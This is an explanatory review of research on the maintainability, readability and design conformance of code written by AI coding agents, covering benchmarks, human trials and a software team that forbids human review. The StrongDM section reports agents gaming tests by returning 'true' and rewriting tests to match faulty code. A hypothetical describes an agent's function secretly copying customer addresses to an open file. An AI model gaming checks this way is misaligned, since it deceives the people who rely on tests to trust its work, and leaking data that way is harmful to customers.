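| Model | Erosion, standard prompt | Erosion, anti-slop prompt | Strict rate, standard | Strict rate, anti-slop |
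|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

With the anti-slop prompt, two of the three models had less erosion than the average human project. Much of the gap between agents and humans therefore seems to come from agents' default behavior rather than limits on their ability. The prompt did not stop the decline, though, and only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. A prompt that told agents to plan before coding reduced erosion less and lowered the strict rate by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.4 for the anti-slop prompt. Both prompts raised costs, by 12.1% on average.

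The loss of correctness is less certain than it looks. GPT-5.5's drop of 5.6 points is 11 checkpoints out of 196. Each prompt was run only once, and a single mistake early in a problem can account for several of the 11.

Newer models have improved on some of these measures. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, as of November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best strict rate (16.3%) and Claude Opus 5.5 had the best core rate (74.0%). Astra's verbosity at its higher effort setting was 0.16, below the human average. Erosion has not improved in the same way. Among models released after the original study, it ranges from 0.47 for Claude Fable 5.1 to 0.79 for GPT-6 Sol, so some are worse than the models they replaced. More effort seems to help. Opus 5.5's erosion was 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at the extra-high setting, which cost about four times as much per checkpoint.

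### Low erosion is easy to get

Agents can almost eliminate erosion if they receive complexity measurements while they work. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) measured the functions an agent had just edited, listed any with a cyclomatic complexity above 6, and asked the agent to bring them under the limit before it continued. Agents in the control group received reminders equally often, but without measurements.

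On 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems, the lists cut erosion to nearly zero for all four models tested. GPT-6 Luna's erosion had been 0.70 with the plain reminder. Claude Haiku 5.5's had little room to fall further, because the reminder alone had already lowered it by 0.38.

The researchers then checked how the agents had reduced erosion. In both groups, they took every function called from only one place and moved its code back to where the call had been. For the three models other than Haiku, only 8–18% of the difference in erosion remained. Most of the improvement had come from splitting large functions into smaller ones, much as in the example with function A. The agents did simplify some of the logic, since the total number of branches fell by 14–21% for those three models. But on another benchmark, Commit0, where agents rebuild Python libraries, two of the models hardly reduced branching.

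Splitting a function is a normal way to make code clearer, so this doesn't prove that the improvement was cosmetic. But if the tidier code were much easier to extend, we might expect agents to pass more of the later tests, and they didn't. The researchers found no detectable effect on correctness for any single model. Across all four models combined, giving agents both complexity lists and reports on untested lines lowered the pass rate on SlopCodeBench by an estimated 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.6 to a gain of 0.1. The researchers did find a small loss when they used one of their other statistical models. Chapados and colleagues think the benefits may appear only in much larger programs that change many more times, but this hasn't been tested.

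SlopCodeBench's data also gives little reason to expect a benefit. Orlanski and colleagues used correlations to check whether several measures at one checkpoint predicted results at the next. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
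| Complexity of the worst function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion predicts almost nothing about whether the agent will pass the next checkpoint, and it only weakly predicts the cost. The researchers tried eight variations on the erosion formula, and the correlation with the pass rate stayed close to zero. The number of lines predicts both better, probably in part because programs are longest at the late checkpoints, when the requirements may also be hardest.

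### Comparing agent code with human code directly

Agents also struggle with their own code in other benchmarks. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) tests agents both on single rounds of work that start from a correct reference codebase and over several rounds in which they build on their own code. Most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher on the single rounds. The agent that scored best on single rounds came third when it had to build on its own code.

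A gap that size reflects both code that is hard to change and code that was already wrong, so it is weaker evidence of poor maintainability than it seems. An agent that misunderstood an early requirement carries the bug forward and fails later tests, even if the code is easy to change. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which grades what an agent leaves after 20 successive requests, takes this view of long unattended work, treating whether anyone has verified the inherited code as the central question, ahead of who wrote it.

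*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows agents through a series of edits based on the history of real software projects. It treats the pass rate at later stages as evidence of how well the early decisions hold up. Orlanski and colleagues object that such benchmarks start from projects that humans built, so the agent never has to build on a bad initial design of its own. The projects are also public, so a model may have seen their later versions in training.

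A fair test has to keep the task fixed and change only the existing code. As *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) points out, an ordinary SWE-bench task comes with one version of the project, so no one can tell a hard task from a messy codebase. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, deal with this by creating a second version. Their method, CodeThread, has four steps:

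1. Take a task from an existing benchmark and find the functions that matter for it. Delete the bodies of those functions but keep their names and inputs.
2. Have an agent fill in the missing code from a written description. The human version is the code that was there originally.
3. Keep the agent's version only if it passes all the tests that the original code passed and still fails the tests for the benchmark's issue. This removes versions that are broken and versions that have already solved the next task by accident.
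4. Give the same agent the benchmark's issue twice, once on top of the human version and once on top of the agent version, and grade both results with the benchmark's tests.

The researchers applied this to four models and four benchmarks. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of tasks solved when the agent built on agent code instead of human code. It covers only the tasks where all four models had produced a usable version. The paper gives the count of 16 for FeatBench, and the other counts follow from its percentages.

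| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on code written by agents in 12 of the 16 comparisons, better in three and the same in one. Many of these differences mean very little by themselves because they come from only one or two tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, every difference is a single task. On FeatBench, GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points is two tasks, and Claude's gain of 6.2 points is one. GLM's drop of 13.1 points on SWE-bench Pro is much stronger evidence because it amounts to 34 tasks.

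The overall pattern is more convincing than any one cell. Using all the tasks available for each model, Patel and colleagues found 454 cases where the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. It succeeded only on the human code in 64.3% of them (about 292) and only on the agent code in the other 162 or so. The agent therefore had about 130 fewer successes on agent code across roughly 2,500 pairs, which gives the figure of about five percentage points.

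The researchers ran each case only once, and an agent that fails a task on one run may pass it on another, so some of the 454 disagreements are due to chance. But chance alone should split them about equally between the two versions, or roughly 227 each. A split of 292 to 162 would be very unlikely by chance, even allowing for tasks that appear several times under different models.

The average loss was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), at 8.2 points, compared with 6.3 for new features and 4.1 for bug fixes. This fits the idea that poor structure does the most harm when the next task is to restructure the code. However, the refactoring figure comes from only 70 tasks, and GPT-5 did slightly better on agent code in those tasks.

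The human version may also have had an advantage unrelated to its quality. These projects are public, so the models were probably trained on the original functions, and perhaps on the human fix too. A fix partly recalled from training may be easier to apply to the code it was written for, and the study doesn't rule this out.

### What predicted the failures

Patel and colleagues then looked for features that distinguish the cases where only the human code led to success from those where only the agent code did. They had complete data for 405 of the 454 cases. For each case, they calculated how much the two versions differed in cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and number of executable statements, before and after the second task.

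None of the four differences in the starting code predicted whether an agent would succeed only with the human version. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.92 to 1.03, where 1 means no effect. The only size or complexity measure associated with the outcome was the number of statements added, measured after the second task. When an agent added more statements to the agent code than to the human code, it was more likely to fail on the agent code. The extra statements could be a symptom of the agent struggling with the task rather than a cause of the failure.

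The clearest difference in the starting code was in how it dealt with bad input and errors. The researchers counted three kinds of change:

- The agent adds or removes a check that stops the function on some inputs.
- The agent quietly substitutes a default value where the human code would have raised an error.
- The agent raises a different type of error or catches one that the human code lets through.

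The odds that only the human code led to success were 1.83 times as high for versions with such a change as for versions without one (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). A language model assigned these labels, but a person who audited 50 of them agreed with 48, and a second model's labels gave a similar result.

This might happen with the mailing list. Suppose the original `clean_list` crashes on any entry with no address, and an agent rewrites it to skip those entries silently. Both versions pass the shop's two tests. Later the shop asks for a report of customers whose address is missing, and the report's code relies on `clean_list` to raise an error when it reaches one. The report works with the original but finds no customers with the agent's version. Cyclomatic complexity would hardly change, because the agent's extra check adds only one point.

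Differences in behavior explain only a minority of the failures. The researchers had another language model examine 262 cases where the agent had failed on agent code that behaved differently from the human code. The model traced the failing test to that difference in only 54 cases (20.6%). It classified 74.4% of the failures as unrelated to the difference, and their causes remain unknown. The full set of features also explains little of the variation in outcomes.

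The error-handling cases may not be about maintainability. The two versions were equivalent only as far as the existing tests could show. The tests for the second task came from developers working with the human version, so they may depend on undocumented details of its behaviour. Where they do, the problem is mainly that the agent's code behaves slightly differently, rather than that it is harder to change. A more thorough test suite would have caught the difference before anyone built on the code. At least part of the problem is therefore something that automated checks could catch if someone wrote them, which is more hopeful than a problem that no check could catch.

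This suggests that erosion and verbosity, as measured in SlopCodeBench, describe the shape of code but don't help much in predicting whether the next change will succeed. SlopCodeBench is a very different study from CodeThread, and its own correlations between these measures and the pass rate are also close to zero. But I wouldn't conclude that structure is irrelevant. In CodeThread, the agent only filled in a few functions whose names and inputs humans had already chosen, so it had little opportunity to create a bad design. The estimates are also imprecise. The interval for cyclomatic complexity runs from 0.53 to 1.61, which is compatible with a fairly large effect in either direction. And both studies mostly measure whether the change worked, while poor structure may show up first in how long the change takes.

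### What happens to human developers

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) did measure time. The trial had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to new participants, who had to extend them without AI.

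The developers who took over AI-assisted code were slightly faster, and the code scored slightly higher on CodeHealth, a commercial measure of maintainability, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial therefore found no sign that AI assistance had made the code harder to change. In the first phase, the assistants had cut the median time by 30.7%.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reached a gloomier conclusion from roughly 800 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The researchers compared changes in these projects after adoption with changes over the same period in similar projects that had not adopted Cursor. Adopters wrote much more code at first, but the increase faded after about two months. Static analysis warnings rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 40%, and both increases lasted.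 The researchers' statistical model suggests that these increases were a major cause of the later slowdown.

That last result conflicts with the weak correlations in SlopCodeBench and CodeThread, but the evidence for it is less direct. Projects were not randomly assigned to use Cursor, and teams may adopt a new tool just as they begin a burst of work that would fade anyway.

The two studies of human developers also differ in how much the AI could do without supervision. Participants in *Echoes of AI* worked on one contained feature with the assistants of the time, and could read and correct what the assistant suggested. Cursor's agent can make larger changes with less supervision, although the Cursor study doesn't show how each team used it. Neither study measured how long people took to change code that an agent had written alone. Patel and colleagues also left this measurement out of CodeThread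 because it would have required recruiting many developers.

The results may still be compatible, because the studies hold different things constant. In *Echoes of AI*, everyone built the same feature, so the trial tests whether AI-assisted code is harder to change than other code that does the same job. In the Cursor study, the amount of code could vary, and it increased. Even if each piece were as easy to change as human-written code, the project as a whole could become harder to work on because there is more of it. SlopCodeBench offers some support for this reading, since the number of lines already there was the best predictor of what the next change would cost.

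## Can readability be measured, and does it still matter?

Before changing a program, a person or an agent has to work out what it does. Software can predict fairly well how people will rate the readability of a short piece of code, but it is much worse at predicting whether they will understand it. If agents make all the changes, human readability may matter less for maintenance, but it still matters to anyone who has to check what the program does.

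### Predicting how people rate code

In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, Buse and Weimer (2010) showed 100 snippets of Java code to 120 students at the University of Virginia. Each snippet contained three simple statements, and the snippets averaged 7.7 lines. The students rated every snippet from 1 to 5, using their own idea of "readable".

The researchers averaged the ratings for each snippet and trained a model to separate more readable snippets from less readable ones. The model used only features that a computer can count, such as line length, indentation and the number of names per line. The best versions classified 75–80% of the snippets correctly. The model's scores correlated at 0.71 with the average ratings, compared with 0.55 for a typical student's ratings.

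The model therefore predicted the group's opinion better than a single student did, which is different from being better at judging code. Each student's ratings reflect personal taste, and much of that cancels out in the average. R-bloggers' *Agreement between code readability ratings given by students* reanalysed the data and found very little agreement between pairs of students, but good agreement between the combined rankings of different year groups.

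Line length and the number of names per line were among the strongest predictors of readability, while the length of the names mattered little. But such features can be misleading. In the mailing-list example, lines average 24 characters in the pairwise version and 30 in the lookup version, partly because the pairwise version uses single-letter names. Judged on line length alone, the pairwise version would wrongly seem more readable.

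The scores had some connection with faults. In 12 open-source projects, developers were more likely to have fixed bugs in functions that the model classed as less readable. But the model missed about half of the functions with bug fixes.

### Rated readability and actual understanding

In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) tested whether people understood code they had read. They recruited 50 students and 13 professional developers and chose 50 Java methods (functions that belong to a larger unit of code) of about 30 to 70 lines from ten real systems. Each participant received up to eight methods and could look at related code or search the web. Participants who said they understood a method then answered three questions about its names and the other code it used, without being able to see it.

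The researchers compared the 444 results with 121 metrics of the code, its documentation and the reader's experience. No metric correlated more than weakly with any measure of understanding, and the strongest correlation was 0.16. Combining metrics raised the correlation with the share of correct answers to 0.37, but the predictions were off by about one question in three on average. Predictions of reading time were off by about two minutes, when the average time was 143 seconds.

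Understanding code depends on what the reader already knows. Results varied slightly more between readers of the same method than between methods read by the same person. Scalabrino and colleagues give the example of four lines of Android code that fetch a website's cookies and attach them to a request. The lines are short and the names are clear, but a reader who doesn't know the library can't tell whether its `getCookie` function might raise an error or return nothing.

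Readers also misjudge their own understanding. They said they understood the method in about 69% of cases, but in roughly three in ten of those (about 20% of all cases), they got at least two of the three questions wrong. In a follow-up interview, one developer said he understood a method, then realised while describing it that he didn't know why it contained a loop. A reviewer could likewise approve an agent's patch while wrongly believing they understood it, and a score based on readers' opinions would count that code as readable.

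### Does cognitive complexity do better?

Cognitive complexity, the measure that penalises nesting, has more support. In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) combined data from ten earlier studies, most with student participants. The data covered 427 code snippets and about 24,000 evaluations.

| What the studies measured | Studies | Snippets | Correlation with cognitive complexity |
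|---|---|---|---|
| Time to understand the code | 9 | 327 | 0.54 |
| Readers' ratings of how easy it was | 4 | 203 | −0.29 |
| Correct answers about the code | 6 | 269 | −0.13 |
| Brain activity while reading | 1 | 12 | 0.00 |

People took longer over complex snippets but gave only slightly fewer correct answers. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers make up for the difficulty by spending more time. If so, the measure may be most useful as a warning to reviewers in a hurry. Length may explain some of the correlation with time, though, because complex snippets also tend to have more lines.

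These results conflict less with those of Scalabrino and colleagues than they seem to. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged the results for each snippet before comparing them, which removes most of the variation between readers. Scalabrino and colleagues tried to predict how one person would do with one method, which is harder. They also used a correlation coefficient that is usually smaller for the same relationship.

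Nearly all the snippets were simple. Only two of the ten studies included any with a score above 15, the level at which the analyzer SonarQube warns about a function by default. The data therefore can't show whether 15 is a sensible limit.

Cognitive complexity ranks the two versions of `clean_list` as most programmers would, but it doesn't account for names. Shortening every name in the lookup version to a single letter would not change its score. All five developers whom Scalabrino and colleagues interviewed mentioned the quality of names.

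### Naur's argument that the text is not enough

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build as they work. He called this understanding a theory, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory in this sense can do a task well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

Naur thought a programmer's theory of a program goes beyond the code and documents in three ways. The programmer can explain how each part relates to the world, justify why each part is as it is, and see how to fit a new demand into the existing design. This last ability depends on noticing that the demand resembles something the program already does. Naur held that rules cannot capture such resemblances, just as they cannot capture how people recognise a face.

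His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. A group of programmers, group A, wrote a compiler that worked very well. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language, and received the annotated code, extensive design notes and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed patches that ignored features already in the design, though the documentation discussed them at length. Group A saw the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, their additions had made the original structure useless.

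Several changes can therefore produce the same correct behaviour, but only some of them fit the design. Naur believed that only someone with the program's theory could tell which. He called a program dead once the team with its theory breaks up, even if it still runs, and thought nobody could rebuild the theory from documents alone. He usually preferred to throw the old code away and let a new team solve the problem afresh.

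Naur's cases show that good documentation was not enough for these teams. They don't show that documentation can never be enough, and he had no comparison group. It is still plausible that good documentation sometimes falls short, and even the mailing-list program illustrates this. The code shows that the shop keeps the first spelling of an address, but not whether anyone cares which spelling is kept. A programmer merging the list with another shop's would need to know that. A coding agent with no memory of earlier sessions is in group B's position, except that it may have no group A to ask.

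### How well do developers understand code they delegated?

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which developers learned Trio, an unfamiliar Python library. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year. They completed two coding tasks, with or without AI assistance, and then immediately took a quiz on the library.

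Anthropic, whose fellowship programme produced the study, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the other group. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells coding tools, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

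How people used the AI seems to have mattered. Participants who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it generate the code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ. PPC Land reports that the highest average, 86%, came from people who generated code and then checked that they understood it. But only about half of the 52 participants used AI, so each group was small. The participants also chose their own approach, since *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) classes their usage as observed rather than assigned. People who were keen to learn may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway.

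PPC Land also reports that participants without AI ran into three times as many errors as those with it, and this extra practice may explain why they did better on debugging.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke compares the trial to *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 MIT study of essay writing, and questions whether it proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber". The MIT study helped popularise the term "cognitive debt", which developers now use for the understanding a team fails to build, or loses, when AI does the work. Unlike technical debt, which is in the code, cognitive debt can exist even when the code is well organised, because a team could be unable to explain code that nobody had read.

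The trial is only indirect evidence of cognitive debt in this sense, because it tested knowledge of a library after less than half an hour's work, not knowledge of a large program after months of delegation. Neither result shows how quickly a team's understanding fades or how much reading would restore it.

### The case for code that nobody reads

If agents write, read and change all the code, making it readable to people takes time and money and brings no benefit. Programmers already accept this for the machine instructions that compilers produce, which hardly anyone reads. Naur's advice that a new team should often discard a dead program and start again also lends some support. If agents make starting again cheap, it matters less whether anyone can understand the old code. Standard measures of tangled code were also poor predictors of whether agents would succeed in the CodeThread experiments.

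StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling access to computer systems, has put this position into practice. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team that McCarthy and two colleagues formed there in July 2025. Its rules forbid people to write or review code. People describe what the software should do, and agents write and revise it until it performs well enough.

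The team began without tests and made little progress. When it added tests, the agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that just returned "true" to pass a narrow test. An agent could also rewrite a test to match faulty code if both were in the same place.

The team therefore moved to scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish. The team often keeps these outside the codebase, much as researchers hold back data from training so they can test a model fairly. A language model judges the results. The team's measure, "satisfaction", is the share of observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

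To run the scenarios, the team built working imitations of services its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour without paying for the real services or reaching their usage limits. It can also imitate failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in a live service.

McCarthy says a late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 made this possible because long runs of agent work began to accumulate correct results rather than errors. That seems to conflict with SlopCodeBench, where much newer models did worse as their programs grew. But those agents never saw the tests that graded them, while StrongDM's can keep revising after a failure. The developer Willison (2026) saw the team demonstrate the system, which is some outside evidence that it works. How well it works is hard to judge, because McCarthy gives no satisfaction scores, fault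 rates or comparison with reviewed code.

### What held-out scenarios can and cannot show

Such scenarios can give good evidence about what users will experience because they cover whole tasks, and an agent can't easily write code to fit scenarios it hasn't seen. Many runs also help find rare failures. If 3,000 independent runs all succeed, the true failure rate is probably below 0.1%.

That figure applies only to the kinds of use the scenarios represent. Running ten scenarios 300 times each reveals very little about an eleventh. An overall satisfaction score also does not show how serious the failures are, because a badly worded message and a leaked password could each count as one unsatisfactory run.

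The judge may make mistakes too. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that no human wrote the tests or built the imitation services. Aktagon's (2026) summary of the article adds that AI systems that build and inspect software may share blind spots. For example, if agents misunderstand how Slack handles a deleted account, they could build the same mistake into both the product and the imitation. Every scenario would then pass, and the mistake would appear only when the product was used with the real Slack.

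Scenarios can also miss things a program does beyond its task. Suppose an agent's version of `clean_list` returns the right addresses but also copies them all to a file that anyone in the company can open. The customers would get the correct newsletters, and a judge looking only at those would pass the program. Someone reading the function would probably notice the extra line. A scenario could catch it only if someone had thought to look for such files.

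A good score today also doesn't show how hard the next change will be. StrongDM could track this by recording how much its agents spend on each new feature. Rising costs would be a warning that the code was getting harder to change, even if no person ever read it.

### Do agents work better on clean code?

The argument against readability is weaker if code that is clear to people also helps agents. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,000 Python programs from programming competitions. It used CodeHealth, the commercial measure from the *Echoes of AI* trial, which rates code from 1 to 10 and gives lower scores for problems such as deep nesting. Half the programs were "healthy", scoring at least 9. The researchers asked AI models to make each program easier to maintain without changing its behaviour, then ran the program's tests.

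Two of the researchers, Borg and Tornhill, work for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth and would gain if companies believed that agents need healthy code. They did report the less favourable results.

| System | Healthy programs it broke | Unhealthy programs it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 19% | 28% |
| gpt-oss | 36% | 47% |
| GLM-4 | 40% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 | 44% | 59% |
| Granite 4.0 | 54% | 63% |
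| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% |
| Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 5% |

The five medium-sized models at the top were 15–30% less likely to break healthy code. The differences for Sonnet 4.5 and for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were not statistically significant, but both worked on only 1,000 programs, so the study could have missed a real effect. Sonnet's result is compatible with a failure rate on healthy code anywhere from 7.1 points lower to 1.6 points higher. Claude Code's failure rate was low partly because it often changed only names and formatting.

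Messy code may not have caused all of the extra failures. A model has more to tidy up in unhealthy programs, and larger edits are more likely to break something. Unhealthy programs may also solve harder problems. Borg and colleagues limited the programs to 60–120 lines, which reduces differences in size but not in difficulty. Even combined with two other measures, CodeHealth was only slightly better than chance at predicting which individual programs a model's edits would break.

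The study also leaves out much of what people mean by readability. The researchers removed all comments before the test, and the problems CodeHealth found concerned structure rather than names. Clean structure probably helps weaker models and may still help stronger ones a little. The experiment doesn't show whether agents need good names and comments.

### Readability for changes and for oversight

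When code is read in order to change it, it needs to be readable to whoever makes the change. If that is always an agent, a team can measure which style leads to the fewest failures and lowest costs, then use that style even if people dislike it. Human preferences are only a rough guide here, and they can conflict. One developer told Scalabrino and colleagues that a general-purpose type made a method easier to extend but harder to understand.

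Even if agents make every change, oversight still requires a person to read the code and understand what it does, perhaps after a security failure or before trusting it with payments. People may have to read more than before, since there is more code to check that they did not write. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) cites research from 2023 in which programmers with AI help tended to spend more time reviewing code than writing it.

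Stanford Law School raises the related question of who is responsible when software fails. Existing legal frameworks are based on the assumption that someone looked at the work, and at StrongDM nobody did. Readable code would make it easier to establish what caused a failure, but it would not settle who is responsible. An AI reviewer could do some of the reading, but people would need a reason to trust what it reported.

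Oversight doesn't require every line to be easy to read. For the mailing list, a person might check only the code that stores or sends customers' addresses and test the rest with scenarios. At StrongDM, the equivalent would be the code that decides who gets access to a customer's systems. The person checking it would still need enough skill to recognise a fault, and the AI users in Shen and Tamkin's trial fell furthest behind in debugging.

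## Does agent work respect the design of the system it changes?

A person can understand every line of a patch without knowing whether it fits the rest of the system. In the largest evaluation so far, agents broke at least one of the project's design constraints in 36–43% of their patches, and whether a patch passed the tests barely predicted whether it broke a constraint. However, tests could have checked some of those constraints. A study of whole Java projects also found no clear increase in common architectural faults during the first six months after developers began using agents.

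### Hiding the decisions that may change

In his 1972 paper *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, David Parnas proposed listing the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then building each part of the program to hide one of them from the other parts. He called this information hiding. If a decision changes later, only the part that hides it has to change. Programmers had often divided a program by the steps it performs instead, such as reading the input, sorting it and printing the result.

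Suppose the shop keeps its subscribers in a text file, with one address per line. One function sends the newsletter and another counts the subscribers. In the "open" design, both read the file themselves:

```python
def send_newsletter(text: str) -> None:
    for line in open("subscribers.txt"):
        send(line.strip(), text)

def count_subscribers() -> int:
    return len(open("subscribers.txt").readlines())
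```

In the "hidden" design, only one function knows that the file exists:

```python
def subscribers() -> list[str]:
    return [line.strip() for line in open("subscribers.txt")]

def send_newsletter(text: str) -> None:
    for address in subscribers():
        send(address, text)

def count_subscribers() -> int:
    return len(subscribers())
```

Like the two versions of `clean_list`, these designs give the same results today, so tests of those results don't distinguish them. When the shop moves its list to a database, the hidden design requires the programmer to rewrite `subscribers`, while the open design requires finding every function that reads the file. That is easy with two functions, but with forty, the programmer will probably miss one.

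A static analyzer such as ArchUnit can enforce a rule like "only this part may read the file", but someone first has to decide that the rule is worth having. If the shop never moves its list but starts sending text messages, hiding the file helps very little, because the code that assumes every subscriber has an email address must change either way. Whether a division is good depends partly on a prediction of what will change, which the code doesn't contain.

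*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) defines architectural erosion as the gradual divergence between the architecture a team intended and the one it has built. (SlopCodeBench's "structural erosion" instead measures how much complexity is in the largest functions.) Suppose the shop has the hidden design, and an agent adds an unsubscribe page that opens `subscribers.txt` directly. The page works and the tests pass, but moving the list now means changing the code in two places.

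### A fix that passed the tests twice

Django is a Python framework for building websites, and it works with several database systems. Wesseling reported in *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield* that a form could list the same option more than once. For example, if a form offers every author with a published book, an author with two books could appear twice because each book produces a match.

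Wesseling's patch, attached to Django's *Ticket #11707*, added a call to `distinct()`, which tells the database to drop duplicate rows. Its test counted how often an option appeared. A maintainer accepted the patch but soon had to revert it because it caused errors on PostgreSQL. As the user urandom explained in *Distinct queries will cause errors with some custom model fields*, the database has to compare rows to find duplicates, and PostgreSQL cannot compare values in columns of its `point` type. Another developer found that the patch also failed on Oracle's database with long text fields.

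The fault then stayed open for nearly ten years. According to Django's email log of the same ticket (2011), the final fix went in on 27 October 2020. Before that, reviewers had compared three solutions:

- `distinct()` removes duplicates in the database, with the problem already described.
- `dict.fromkeys()` removes them in Python, after the database has returned them.
- `Exists()` asks the database whether each option has at least one match, so duplicates never arise.

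They chose `Exists()`. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later gave the issue to Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The agent added `distinct()`, as Wesseling had, and its patch passed all of SWE-bench's tests.

Yu and colleagues use this case to argue for judging design as well as behaviour, but a test could have caught this fault. The test would have needed a table with a `point` column on PostgreSQL or a long text field on Oracle. During the ticket's long history, a maintainer complained that no test reproduced the original failure, and Wesseling replied that it was hard for him to test. `distinct()` still passes SWE-bench's tests, so they evidently don't cover the failure either.

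The agent mainly lacked knowledge from outside the code. Django has to work with databases and column types that other people choose, and in this case one of those choices had already caused a failure. The ticket's two-sentence description doesn't mention this, but a developer who read the comments below it would have known to avoid `distinct()`.

### How SWE-Shield turns reviews into constraints

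Most projects have many such lessons in old review discussions. Yu and colleagues built the SWE-Shield benchmark to test whether agents respect them. Each design constraint in SWE-Shield describes a design problem, one or more acceptable ways to handle it, and when each applies. The benchmark excludes simple style rules and comments that only described a bug.

They built the benchmark in four steps:

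1. A language model read review discussions six comments at a time and extracted each design suggestion with its reasons.
2. Software compared the code before and after the review, and a model judged whether the developer had adopted the suggestion.
3. The software grouped similar suggestions, and a model merged them into constraints. This produced 10,885 constraints.
4. The researchers matched constraints to issues in SWE-bench Verified and in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger changes. A constraint could come from the review of the pull request that fixed the issue, or from another review that resembled the fix.

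Two people then checked all 2,458 matches and kept 1,787. These cover 495 issues from six projects, an average of about 3.6 constraints per issue.

The method makes agents look worse when it takes constraints from the review of the fix itself. A reviewer may have raised such a constraint only after seeing the human developer's first draft, so the agent has to anticipate a comment that the developer may not have anticipated either. Yu and colleagues found that some human fixes approved by maintainers also broke constraints, but they don't report how many, so it is impossible to say whether agents do worse than people.

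### What the agents got right

Three language models voted on whether each patch satisfied each constraint, broke it, or was not subject to it. Their verdicts matched those of human experts about 81% of the time. A patch counts as satisfying the design only if it meets every constraint that applies to it.

| Agent and model | Passed the tests | Met every applicable constraint | Broke at least one | No constraint applied |
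|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Pro issues** | | | | |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 41.5% | 39.9% | 18.6% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | 18.2% | 40.7% | 43.1% | 16.2% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 30.4% | 39.1% | 41.1% | 19.8% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.7% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 12.6% |
| **SWE-bench Verified issues** | | | | |
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | 70.2% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% |
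| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 21.0% |

The satisfaction rates of 33–50% understate how well the agents did, because they count a patch as unsatisfactory when no constraint applied to it. Without those patches, the agents met every constraint in 43–57% of cases. The measure is also strict because a patch must meet every constraint. An agent that met each constraint 80% of the time would meet all three constraints on a patch only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

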